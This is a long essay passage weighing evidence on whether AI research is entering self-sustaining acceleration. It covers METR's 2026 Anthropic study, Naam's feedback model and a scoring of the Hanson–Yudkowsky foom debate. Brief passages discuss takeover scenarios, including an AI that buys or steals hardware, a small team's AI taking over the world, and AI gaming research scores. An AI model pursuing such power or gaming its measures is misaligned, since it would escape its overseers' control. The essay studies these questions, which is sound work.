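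Christiano used "slow" to describe the years of growth expected before the fastest part, and the fastest part was always going to be short. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years, counting from a critical point that AI had not yet reached. Christiano is counting from the AI of November 2026, and he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence is less than a year away.

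## The sceptics' case that no explosion has begun, and the 2026 measurements

Christiano's one-in-three forecast assumes that AI will soon speed up its own development. It also assumes that each speed-up will help bring about the next, which sceptics doubt.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculated that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". Naam is a technologist and science-fiction writer who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people did. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but argues that the current evidence does not point to a sudden explosion any time soon.

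### Naam's feedback calculation

On how strong the loop is, Naam cites the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by nine economists. In a note about the paper for METR (2026), two of them explain that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to fully autonomous growth, so the paper instead examines whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

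The model splits the feedback into separate links, each with its own elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The investment firm Paradigm singles out one elasticity as critical in the notes to its *RSI Simulator*, a web game inspired by the paper. This elasticity measures how strongly the rate of discovery responds to the ability of current models, and it is a product of several others.

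A simplified version with two inputs shows where the threshold lies. The first input is how much more productive research becomes each time AI's capability doubles. The second is how much more work the next doubling takes, which accounts for diminishing returns, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of capability takes twice as much work as the one before. If each doubling also makes research twice as productive, the next takes as long as the last, and the feedback loop is just strong enough to keep a steady pace without outside help. If research becomes only 10% more productive, the next doubling takes 1.8 times as long (2 ÷ 1.1). If it becomes 2.5 times as productive, each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the whole infinite series takes five years.

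The strength of the loop, r, is the logarithm of the productivity gain divided by the logarithm of the extra work. The loop sustains itself if r is 1 or more, so a loop that would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so has an r of 0.1 to 0.2. In the example, each doubling of capability would make research 7% to 15% more productive, but sustaining the loop would require a 100% gain.

Progress doesn't stop when r is below 1, because companies keep adding researchers and chips. Naam argues that holding the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Here the loop works like the uranium pile below its critical point. If growing investment alone would produce a pace of 1, an r of 0.2 adds 0.2, then another 0.04, and so on, and the total approaches 1/(1 − r), or 1.25. On Naam's estimate, AI's help would in the long run make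 progress 11% to 25% faster than the same growth in people and chips would alone.

This is the most useful form of the sceptics' claim because it specifies how far away the threshold is. But it depends heavily on a poorly known quantity, the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. The economists call this the most uncertain relationship in their model and describe their estimates of its parameters as very loose and a first draft. They list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Naam himself writes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

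The strength of the loop can also change. r might rise sharply if AI went from completing parts of a research project, with people doing the rest, to running the whole project. Paradigm suggests that self-improvement may come in spurts, with AI sustaining its own acceleration until computing power or data runs short. So even if Naam's figure is right for 2026, it could be wrong a year later.

Even a feedback loop above the threshold might not produce the vertical climb that the word "explosion" suggests. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. He focuses on the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, which must rapidly approach zero for growth to approach infinity on a fixed date.

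In the five-year example, each doubling had to be quicker than the one before. If building and testing a new model always took at least three months, and each model brought one doubling, the eighth doubling would reach that limit and progress would settle at four doublings a year, which is still extraordinarily fast. If each model brought a larger gain than the last, growth could outpace any exponential without ever becoming vertical, a possibility that Ord thinks others have neglected.

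### METR's study of Anthropic

Naam also wrote that he saw no signs of acceleration. Less than six weeks later, on 5 November, METR published the strongest evidence so far against that part of his case. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used data that no outsider had previously been able to study in such detail.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study in full. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models for the work.

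To measure capability, METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of the tasks an AI can complete. When the index rises twice as fast, task length doubles twice as often. If task length had been doubling every six months, it would have grown fourfold in a year, and at the new rate it would grow sixteenfold.

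Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure from 1.9 to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same numbers. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, and either could explain the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

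METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 on the central estimate. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

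Readers have to take the 80% largely on trust. Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to remove information that could speed up other developers. The report quotes an Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation for the acceleration, but the explanation itself is replaced with "[redacted non-AI factor]".

The critic Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stresses that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. That did give the company a reason to make its progress look fast. Salvaggio also says Anthropic commissioned the report, but according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic invited METR in, and METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work.

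Anthropic also had a reason to appear slower, because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is reached when AI doubles the pace of development. In the public version of an August document, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

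### Other explanations for the steeper line

The best objection to METR's reading is that the steeper line is real but may have a different cause. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the industry's best scores had already started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If AI assistance had then doubled the field's speed again, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, and they aren't. Instead, each company's rate doubled once, at different times. Nobody credited OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

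This fits METR's view that other factors helped to start the acceleration, but it does not explain why METR, having seen the hidden evidence, thinks AI is mostly responsible for the pace now. A company might speed up because of a new training method and then keep up that pace because of its AI agents. The public data isn't enough to separate these two causes.

The shape of the line is uncertain too. dprkay prefers a reading in which progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached double the old rate. But dprkay found that METR's graph also fit quite well with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, which was a large advance on earlier models, followed by growth at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old rate.

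Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump and no lasting change in the speed of progress. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress when the underlying rate has stayed the same, and the research group Epoch AI corrects for this in its tests for acceleration.

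Benchmarks may also be getting worse at measuring the abilities that matter. Two weeks after the Anthropic study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Google DeepMind's report and the share of work done by AI

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

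A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI can do more and more of the work while the pace stays the same, as Naam suspects is happening. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after another month of development. But his remark about what contributed to the gains does not measure how fast they came, so the October report is better evidence on the pace.

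When AI takes over a larger share of the work, the work may not speed up in proportion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents instantly did a quarter of a researcher's work. The researcher would finish about 1.3 times as fast. If the agents' share doubled to half, the researcher would finish twice as fast, so doubling the share would raise the pace by only 50%. Checking the agents' work would reduce the gain, while new experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for would add to it.

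Counts of code are hard to interpret too. Anthropic says its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that this implies coding agents had at least doubled each researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed. The difference between an eightfold rise in code and a twofold rise in output shows how much a count of code can overstate productivity gains.

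### Patel's change of mind

Patel was a moderate sceptic until recently. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. He thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months.

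Patel cited METR's doubled pace, along with figures on how much companies use AI. During the summer, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000. Anthropic said that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. These figures show very rapid adoption, but they are weaker evidence on r, because a company can spend seven times as much on agents without making seven times as many discoveries.

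Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He grants Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking deep new questions in mathematics. He thinks this matters less for AI research, because mathematicians want understanding while AI companies mostly want methods that work. A system that tirelessly tests combinations of known ideas could find many such methods. In support, he mentions a researcher friend's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

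Patel answered some readers' objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, who used AI at work every day, said he was seeing nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, but said his argument depended only on AI being good at AI research. He said it could then compress all the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year, and the resulting models would be better at ordinary work too. This is a fair answer, since poor results in most jobs would not show that the research loop is weak.

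The researcher Cindy Wu raised the harder problem of defining a score that tracks real ability and that an AI can't game. Someone has to do this before an AI can push the score up, and she thinks it is most of the work. Patel replied that AI research already has good scores, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that methods developed for one task often help with others, as the transformer did when it spread from translation to text and images.

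That reply works better for the early part of training, where predicting text is itself the goal, than for long and messy jobs, where a model can score well without being competent. METR measured the doubled pace on well-specified tasks, and it calls the link to broader ability uncertain. So the evidence for Patel's new view is strongest in the kind of work he already thought AI would do well.

### How the camps read the same figures

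Mowshowitz, who fears a fast takeoff, found nothing surprising in METR's study. He puts the current speed-up several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and thinks a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. He stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though he regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He makes a good point against people who had expected little change, such as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

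Gradualists can cite the study with at least as much justification. METR describes AI much like the mediocre self-improver that Christiano expected to come first, one that accelerates research considerably but can't yet handle the most important parts of training alone. Yudkowsky's Wright brothers comparison allowed for a useless prototype followed by a machine that flies, but the AI of 2026 is a prototype that is already very useful. Yudkowsky could still reply that the critical point lies ahead.

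If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI sped up first and took the lead, and Anthropic then caught up and passed it. That is closer to Hanson's picture of competitors who overtake one another than to a local takeoff, in which one project leaves everyone else behind. Without that history, Anthropic's speed-up might suggest a local takeoff, since Google DeepMind reported that it hadn't sped up.

Sceptics can point to Google DeepMind's steady index, to the 1.4 for all developers, and to the lack of evidence in METR's report that AI is improving itself without people. It has become hard to argue that there are no signs of acceleration, at least in Anthropic's case. The claim that the acceleration cannot sustain itself has not been refuted, because METR measured the change of pace but not the strength of the feedback loop behind it. Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts in *Does it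 really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that people worried about AI safety should be arguing mainly about explosions.

### What a doubled pace implies

The formula 1/(1 − r) allows a rough comparison of METR's figures with Naam's. The table shows how strong the loop would have to be if AI's help caused the whole change in pace and the new pace were permanent.

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with before | Strength of the loop, r |
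|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 0.66 |

The main estimate from METR's study would make the loop two to five times as strong as Naam calculated, but still only about half as strong as an explosion requires. With all developers included, the result isn't far above the top of his range. So the study could show that Naam's number was too low without overturning his conclusion.

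However, the formula can't show that the threshold is out of reach, because it assumes that the pace has settled. If r had already passed 1, the pace would be rising without limit and would at some moment be exactly double the old one. A doubled pace could equally come from a single burst of progress with r at 0.2. For example, if a company gives capable agents to all its researchers at once, its pace jumps, then falls back as they use up the easy discoveries.

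It therefore matters how long the higher pace lasts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from the higher pace that AI's effect on researchers must already be very large. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. She reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms supplied half of the old pace and compute growth stayed the same, algorithmic progress would have to become three times as fast to double the total pace. If they supplied two-thirds, it would have to become 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times for the speedup in algorithmic progress.

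Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Anthropic would then need the equivalent of 4 to 9 times as much labour to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast. She raises her guess to about 10 times because the company has for months been using up easy discoveries faster than before. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

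The gap between a tenfold gain in labour and a twofold gain in pace helps to explain why researchers' impressions and benchmark trends can differ so much. But the tenfold figure is uncertain. If AI had only doubled researchers' output, the same assumptions would give a total pace 1.2 to 1.3 times the old one. The square root is also a guess. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four leading laboratories to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power, and its two models gave opposite answers. If labour can't easily replace it, a shortage of chips would soon limit progress even with unlimited AI labour.

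Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. The acceleration also compounds in Christiano's 2021 illustration, where the second doubling of speed takes six months and the third takes three. He was describing the whole field, for which METR's figure is 1.4, but if Anthropic alone followed his schedule, its pace would double again by about the middle of 2027. On Naam's account, Anthropic's pace would fall instead, unless the company added people and chips fast enough to sustain it.

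## Scoring the 2008 debate prediction by prediction

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted how fast AI research would move in 2026, so the new measurements can't settle their debate. But both also made predictions about how developers would build AI, and some of those have already proved right or wrong. The fullest attempt to score those predictions is 1a3orn's 2023 review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

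### The method and the verdicts

1a3orn scored only the debate's roughly 700-page book, published in 2013, because a reviewer who picks freely from twenty years of posts and interviews can make almost anyone look good or bad. 1a3orn chose claims on which strong evidence had since appeared, mostly ones that Hanson or Yudkowsky had made more than once. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether the following fifteen years would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky.

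This is an informal version of the likelihood ratio, and it lets a view lose points without being strictly refuted. Its weakness is that the reviewer has to work out what each man's view implied, often from passing remarks. 1a3orn thought a major error was more likely to come from overlooking a statement than from judging one wrongly.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
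| Is the hand-built knowledge base Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will designed AI come before brain emulations? | Yes | Probably not, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | Very little | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
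| Can a good design do without most human knowledge? | Yes | No | Too unclear to call |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | Yes, about ten or fewer | No, AI needs many small ones | Depends on the reading, leans to Hanson |

1a3orn thought Hanson had probably done a little better overall than Yudkowsky, but that weighting the predictions differently could give anything from a rough tie to a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky might tie if Cyc counted for a great deal, but 1a3orn thought computing power should count for at least a little more than Cyc.

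### Cyc and brain emulation

Cyc is a huge database of facts that people have entered by hand in a logical format. For example, it would store the fact that Bob is an engineer as a link between the entries for Bob and for engineers, and a program draws conclusions from such links. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, the program that improved itself for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that AI learned slowly mainly because it had so little knowledge. Hanson found this reasonable, and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge even if they used a different design.

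Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English word in such a program with a random label and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. He thought Cyc might still be able to count but would turn out to know nothing about the real world. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format. Cyc's owner still has customers, but the best modern AI systems don't need Cyc's knowledge.

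Hanson's mistake was clearer than the review suggests. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), by Jotto999, Zack M. Davis pointed to Hanson's prediction that AI would be able to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing. This prediction is unusually easy to score because it gives an order of events and doesn't need a date. Language models made use of ordinary writing first. Davis also quoted Hanson as calling it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. Developers now add other kinds of training, but that remark looks much worse in 2026 than when Davis quoted it.

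A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, who uses the name Algon_33 on Twitter, went further and argued that Hanson's view implied deep learning couldn't work at all. According to Algon_33, Hanson expected each skill to need a lot of custom engineering, which is why he admired Cyc. 1a3orn answered that the Cyc verdict already counted this against Hanson. If Algon_33 is right, though, one line in a table of seven gives this mistake too little weight, because deep learning is the most important development in AI since the debate.

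Hanson's other remarks show that this reading is too strong. In passages that 1a3orn quotes, he cited the success of "massive data beating elegant theories" and expected future superintelligences to rely on enormous computing resources. He seems to have foreseen that data and hardware would matter, but not that one fairly simple network could use them so well.

Hanson's error about emulation was smaller. He thought emulations were only slightly more likely than designed AI to come first, and Yudkowsky said of the timing, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". If Hanson had given emulations a 55% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky had given them 20% (neither man stated a figure), AI arriving first would favour Yudkowsky by 80 to 45, or less than two to one.

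### Sharing between AIs

In 2008 AI researchers were working with many incompatible designs. Yudkowsky thought it would take an immense amount of work to set up a language in which two AIs of different designs could tell each other facts, and even more for them to share the ideas they had formed from those facts. He wrote that even two AIs of the same design would have trouble if they learned about apples separately, because their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many styles and then converge, as cars did after the steam era, and that sharing becomes easier as they converge.

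1a3orn called Hanson the clear winner because developers had converged on neural networks, mostly the transformer. They could adapt a language model to handle images without great difficulty. They could also average the internal numbers of two image generators that had started from the same model to get a sensible mixture of both.

Two commenters said they would have given this one to Yudkowsky. One thought language models had almost no way to exchange knowledge directly. The other pointed out that developers mostly retrain AI systems from scratch and reuse nothing, which Yudkowsky's view would predict and which should be very surprising if Hanson were right.

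A third reader answered that averaging also works on language models if they share a starting point and the early part of their training. One model can also learn from another's output, and hobbyists were already using text from GPT-4 to improve smaller models. The first reader still thought the need for a shared starting point was a huge obstacle, because it rules out most pairs of large models.

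Later research somewhat supports Hanson. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* presents a way to pass knowledge between nearly any two pretrained models, even from a weaker one to a stronger one. It also reports that the standard technique, training one model to imitate another, has serious shortcomings for this purpose. *Subliminal Learning* describes language models passing on behavioural traits through seemingly unrelated data. One reader doubted that a model could pass on detailed knowledge this way, such as hundreds of digits of an invented constant.

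Yudkowsky was wrong that AIs would struggle to find a common language for facts, because language models can use English. 1a3orn wrote in 2023 that AIs were not agent-like enough to exchange content themselves, so people did it for them. But the groups of agents that coordinated in the summer of 2026 could hardly have done so without communicating. Yudkowsky still has a case about the harder problem of moving what one network has learned into another, because developers need special methods or more training to do it.

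Yudkowsky expected similar barriers to keep improvements inside one project. He argued that an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. By 2011 he had conceded that chess programs benefited from shared techniques, but he kept his general view. 1a3orn thought Yudkowsky was "pretty clearly wrong", because a better transformer would help with speech, images and text at many companies.

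The redactions in METR's study of Anthropic support that verdict, because Anthropic would have little reason to hide improvements that other developers couldn't use. But secrecy can also keep gains inside one company, so Yudkowsky's conclusion could still come true for a reason he didn't give.

### Algorithms and computing power

According to 1a3orn, Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He estimated during the debate that, with the right program, a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. He expected better algorithms to supply most of the gains in an intelligence explosion. Hanson said less about this, but he thought AI usually advanced when hardware became cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

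That is close to what happened. Most people date the deep learning boom from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Its developers used techniques others had invented, but ran them on graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months.

One commenter compared how much better algorithms and more computation contributed to progress between 2012 and 2020. Better algorithms let developers match AlexNet with 44 times less computation, while the computation in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Together these make a gain of at least 440,000 times, or about 5.6 powers of ten, of which algorithms account for about 1.6. On these figures, algorithms supplied less than a third of the gain measured in powers of ten, a substantial but not dominant share.

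The same figures show that Hanson's explanation was incomplete. The commenter guessed that the price of a given amount of computation fell less than 44-fold over the period. If so, spending on each training run must have risen more than 200-fold for the runs to grow more than 10,000-fold. Developers' willingness to spend more therefore contributed more to the growth than falling hardware costs did.

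Other readers disputed the comparison. One said the 44-fold gain came from a single narrow measure and exaggerated the general improvement in algorithms. Another cited estimates for computer vision in which algorithms and hardware contributed about equally.

One commenter raised a more basic objection by imagining that someone could send researchers in 2008 either a shipment of modern chips or a set of recent papers, including the 2017 one that introduced the transformer. The commenter thought the papers would get the researchers further, because they would otherwise need years to work out what to do with the chips. 1a3orn also preferred the transformer paper, but still asked what important result anyone had achieved without a lot of computing power.

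The thought experiment is about what researchers needed most, whereas 1a3orn's test is about what people should have expected to see. On that test, the verdict for Hanson seems right. Yudkowsky later told Ngo that AI research relied on so much computation because of researchers' "cognitive limitations", not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right that a much better program could run on an old desktop, and nobody has shown otherwise. But someone who took his estimate seriously in 2008 would not have expected companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips.

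Algorithms may now be contributing a larger share of AI progress relative to compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, which makes better algorithms a more likely explanation. If AI finds better algorithms much faster than people did, trends from 2012 to 2020 will be a poor guide to future progress.

### Human knowledge and the number of insights

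1a3orn declined to pick a winner on how much human knowledge matters. Yudkowsky had argued that humans outcompeted other animals because of the design of their brains, even though those animals had been competing for millions of years longer. Hanson thought that people with somewhat better brains, living alone in a forest, would still be outcompeted by everyone else because of everything civilisation has accumulated. AlphaGo Zero is evidence for Yudkowsky, and language models, which learn from human writing, are evidence for Hanson. 1a3orn also noted that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model listed 18 authors for the data and fewer for the architecture.

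One commenter would have scored this for Hanson, because the AI systems that people were excited about in 2023 mostly imitated experts and "don't make new knowledge themselves". AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, so the claim about new knowledge is out of date. This supports Yudkowsky's side, but only partly, because the models that do such work still start by learning from what people have written.

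The two men disagreed less about insights than the table suggests. Hanson expected a few large insights among many small ones, and doubted that the large ones would come often enough for a project to succeed on them alone. 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson because Sam Altman had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. But 1a3orn thought Yudkowsky did better if "few insights" means that a simple design is enough.

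A commenter objected that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in how much computation and engineering went into it. The commenter offered to bet that within two or three years a system would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with extremely simple code and at most two new insights. Another reader opened a prediction market on the question. Developers have since built systems far more capable than GPT-4, but to settle the question someone would still have to decide what counts as simple code or as an insight.

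Reasoning models are probably the best new evidence for Yudkowsky on this point, because one main idea came shortly before a very large gain in mathematics. Hanson can reply that he always allowed for an occasional large insight.

### How the weighting changes the winner

Hanson wins three of the five clear verdicts and Yudkowsky wins two. Hanson's lead is fragile because his two wins on sharing both follow largely from developers settling on similar designs. If that convergence was three times as likely on Hanson's view as on Yudkowsky's, and it explains both results, together they favour Hanson by three to one. Multiplying them as if they were independent would give nine to one.

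| How the verdicts count | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| All five equally | 2 | 3 |
| The two on sharing count as one, and Cyc counts double | 3 | 2 |
| Only those that bear on the speed or concentration of a takeoff | 0 | 3 |
| All five equally, but the sharing of learned content goes to Yudkowsky | 3 | 2 |

Cyc could fairly count double if it stands for the larger question of whether an AI could learn from raw text. A reader who cares only about the speed of takeoff could reasonably leave out both Cyc and emulation, since neither has much to do with it. These two ways of weighting the five verdicts give different winners.

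The score depends as much on which questions are chosen as on how they are weighted. Commenting on Jotto999's post in 2022, Christiano judged that Yudkowsky had clearly done better than Hanson on how optimistic to be about AI progress, a question 1a3orn did not score. Hanson had arrived at a timeline of about 300 years partly by asking researchers how far their fields had come towards human-level ability. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, had told him that her field had come 5% of the way in 20 years, a rate that implies 400 years for the whole distance. Christiano tried ten of the letter puzzles from her field on an OpenAI model and counted one wrong answer.

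1a3orn concluded that people should rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions, as Hanson did when he used economics to predict that AI designs would converge. Yudkowsky had reasoned about computing power from human evolution and skull size, and had mostly been wrong. But Hanson's survey, also a sober attempt to extrapolate from past progress, produced one of his worst forecasts. Economics seems to have helped him more in predicting how an industry behaves than when a technology arrives.

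Christiano thought Hanson had done better on another question, the size of the winning project, which 1a3orn did not score separately. Yudkowsky had taken seriously the idea that a very small team could build an AI that took over the world. By 2022, Christiano wrote, AI projects cost billions of dollars, and people were mostly asking whether a $10 trillion company could suddenly grow to $300 trillion, the figure he used for the size of the world.

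The commenter habryka, who helps build the LessWrong site, objected that OpenAI had perhaps 30 employees when it released GPT-2. habryka expected teams of about ten to keep advancing the field. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. habryka accepted this as counterevidence and reported having already lost some confidence in small teams.

Adding both questions gives each man one more point. One commenter on 1a3orn's review divided the credit in much the same way, giving Yudkowsky an obvious advantage on short timelines and general designs, and Hanson one on computing power, investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. This division is more informative than any total because it shows that Yudkowsky better foresaw what AI would be like and how soon it would come, while Hanson better foresaw the industry that would build it.

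### What the verdicts imply about takeoff

Hanson's correct predictions about sharing are evidence against a local takeoff, because a project gains less of a lead if others can copy its improvements. But we can infer little from them about whether AI progress overall will explode. An entire industry could take off together, and Hanson expected something like that.

The need to retrain models, which one commenter used to give Yudkowsky a point, doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen either. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research group Forethought examined the objection that training each new generation from scratch takes too long for a rapid explosion. It tentatively concluded that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating if it would otherwise accelerate.

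Computing power matters more directly to how fast an AI could improve. An AI that needs far more hardware to become smarter has to buy, steal or build it, and 1a3orn argues that this would take longer and be easier to notice than finding a better algorithm. Hanson's win on computing power therefore counts heavily against Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that becomes superhuman overnight on a computer in a basement.

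This counts less against a sudden takeoff in a large data centre, where the AI would already have enormous computing power. If such an AI found another 44-fold gain in efficiency within a month, it could do the work of 44 data centres without any new chips. Human researchers took about eight years after AlexNet to achieve a gain of that size, and their experiments needed a lot of computing power. An AI's experiments probably would too, so the question is how much faster it could learn from the same number of experiments.

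Christiano argues in *paulfchristiano's shortform* that evidence from before a takeoff is bound to favour the gradual view, and complains that supporters of a fast takeoff don't admit this. In his example, Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob thinks it could end at any moment between 0 and 1. If the world still exists at time 0.5, the evidence favours Alice by two to one, and at 0.9 it favours her by ten to one. The evidence can only shift towards Alice while the world lasts, but she is wrong if the world ends at 0.95.

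## How the meanings of "foom" and "continuous" have changed

People who argue about takeoff often disagree about what would count as "fast" or "continuous", and the meanings of both words have shifted since 2008. Someone can therefore be right under one meaning and wrong under another on the same evidence.

### From weeks to years

In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that a foom would take "weeks or hours" rather than "years or decades". He expected the resulting AI to quickly produce technology that people would need decades to develop. This would probably include full-scale molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule).

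In a late 2015 blog post about the newly founded OpenAI, Scott Alexander described a "hard takeoff", another name for a fast one, that takes a month. In his example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur, and has started to build a ring around the sun.

Alexander's general definition of a hard takeoff didn't mention time. He described it as "a subjective discontinuity" in how progress in AI research translates into the ability to get things done. Suppose thousands of AIs did a century's worth of AI research in January. AI could then go from cow to Riemann within the month, even though each year's worth of research had brought only a modest gain. That would match Alexander's example but not his definition.

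By 2025 some people were defending a span of years. The LessWrong thread Shlegeris started that summer was about a chart Yudkowsky had drawn in 2008. It put a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence, with a chimpanzee well behind them. A Twitter user had written that the last few years had shown the chart was completely wrong, and Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance". He confirmed in the thread that he meant the time AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. But he also pointed out that the gap was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, which comes to about five years.

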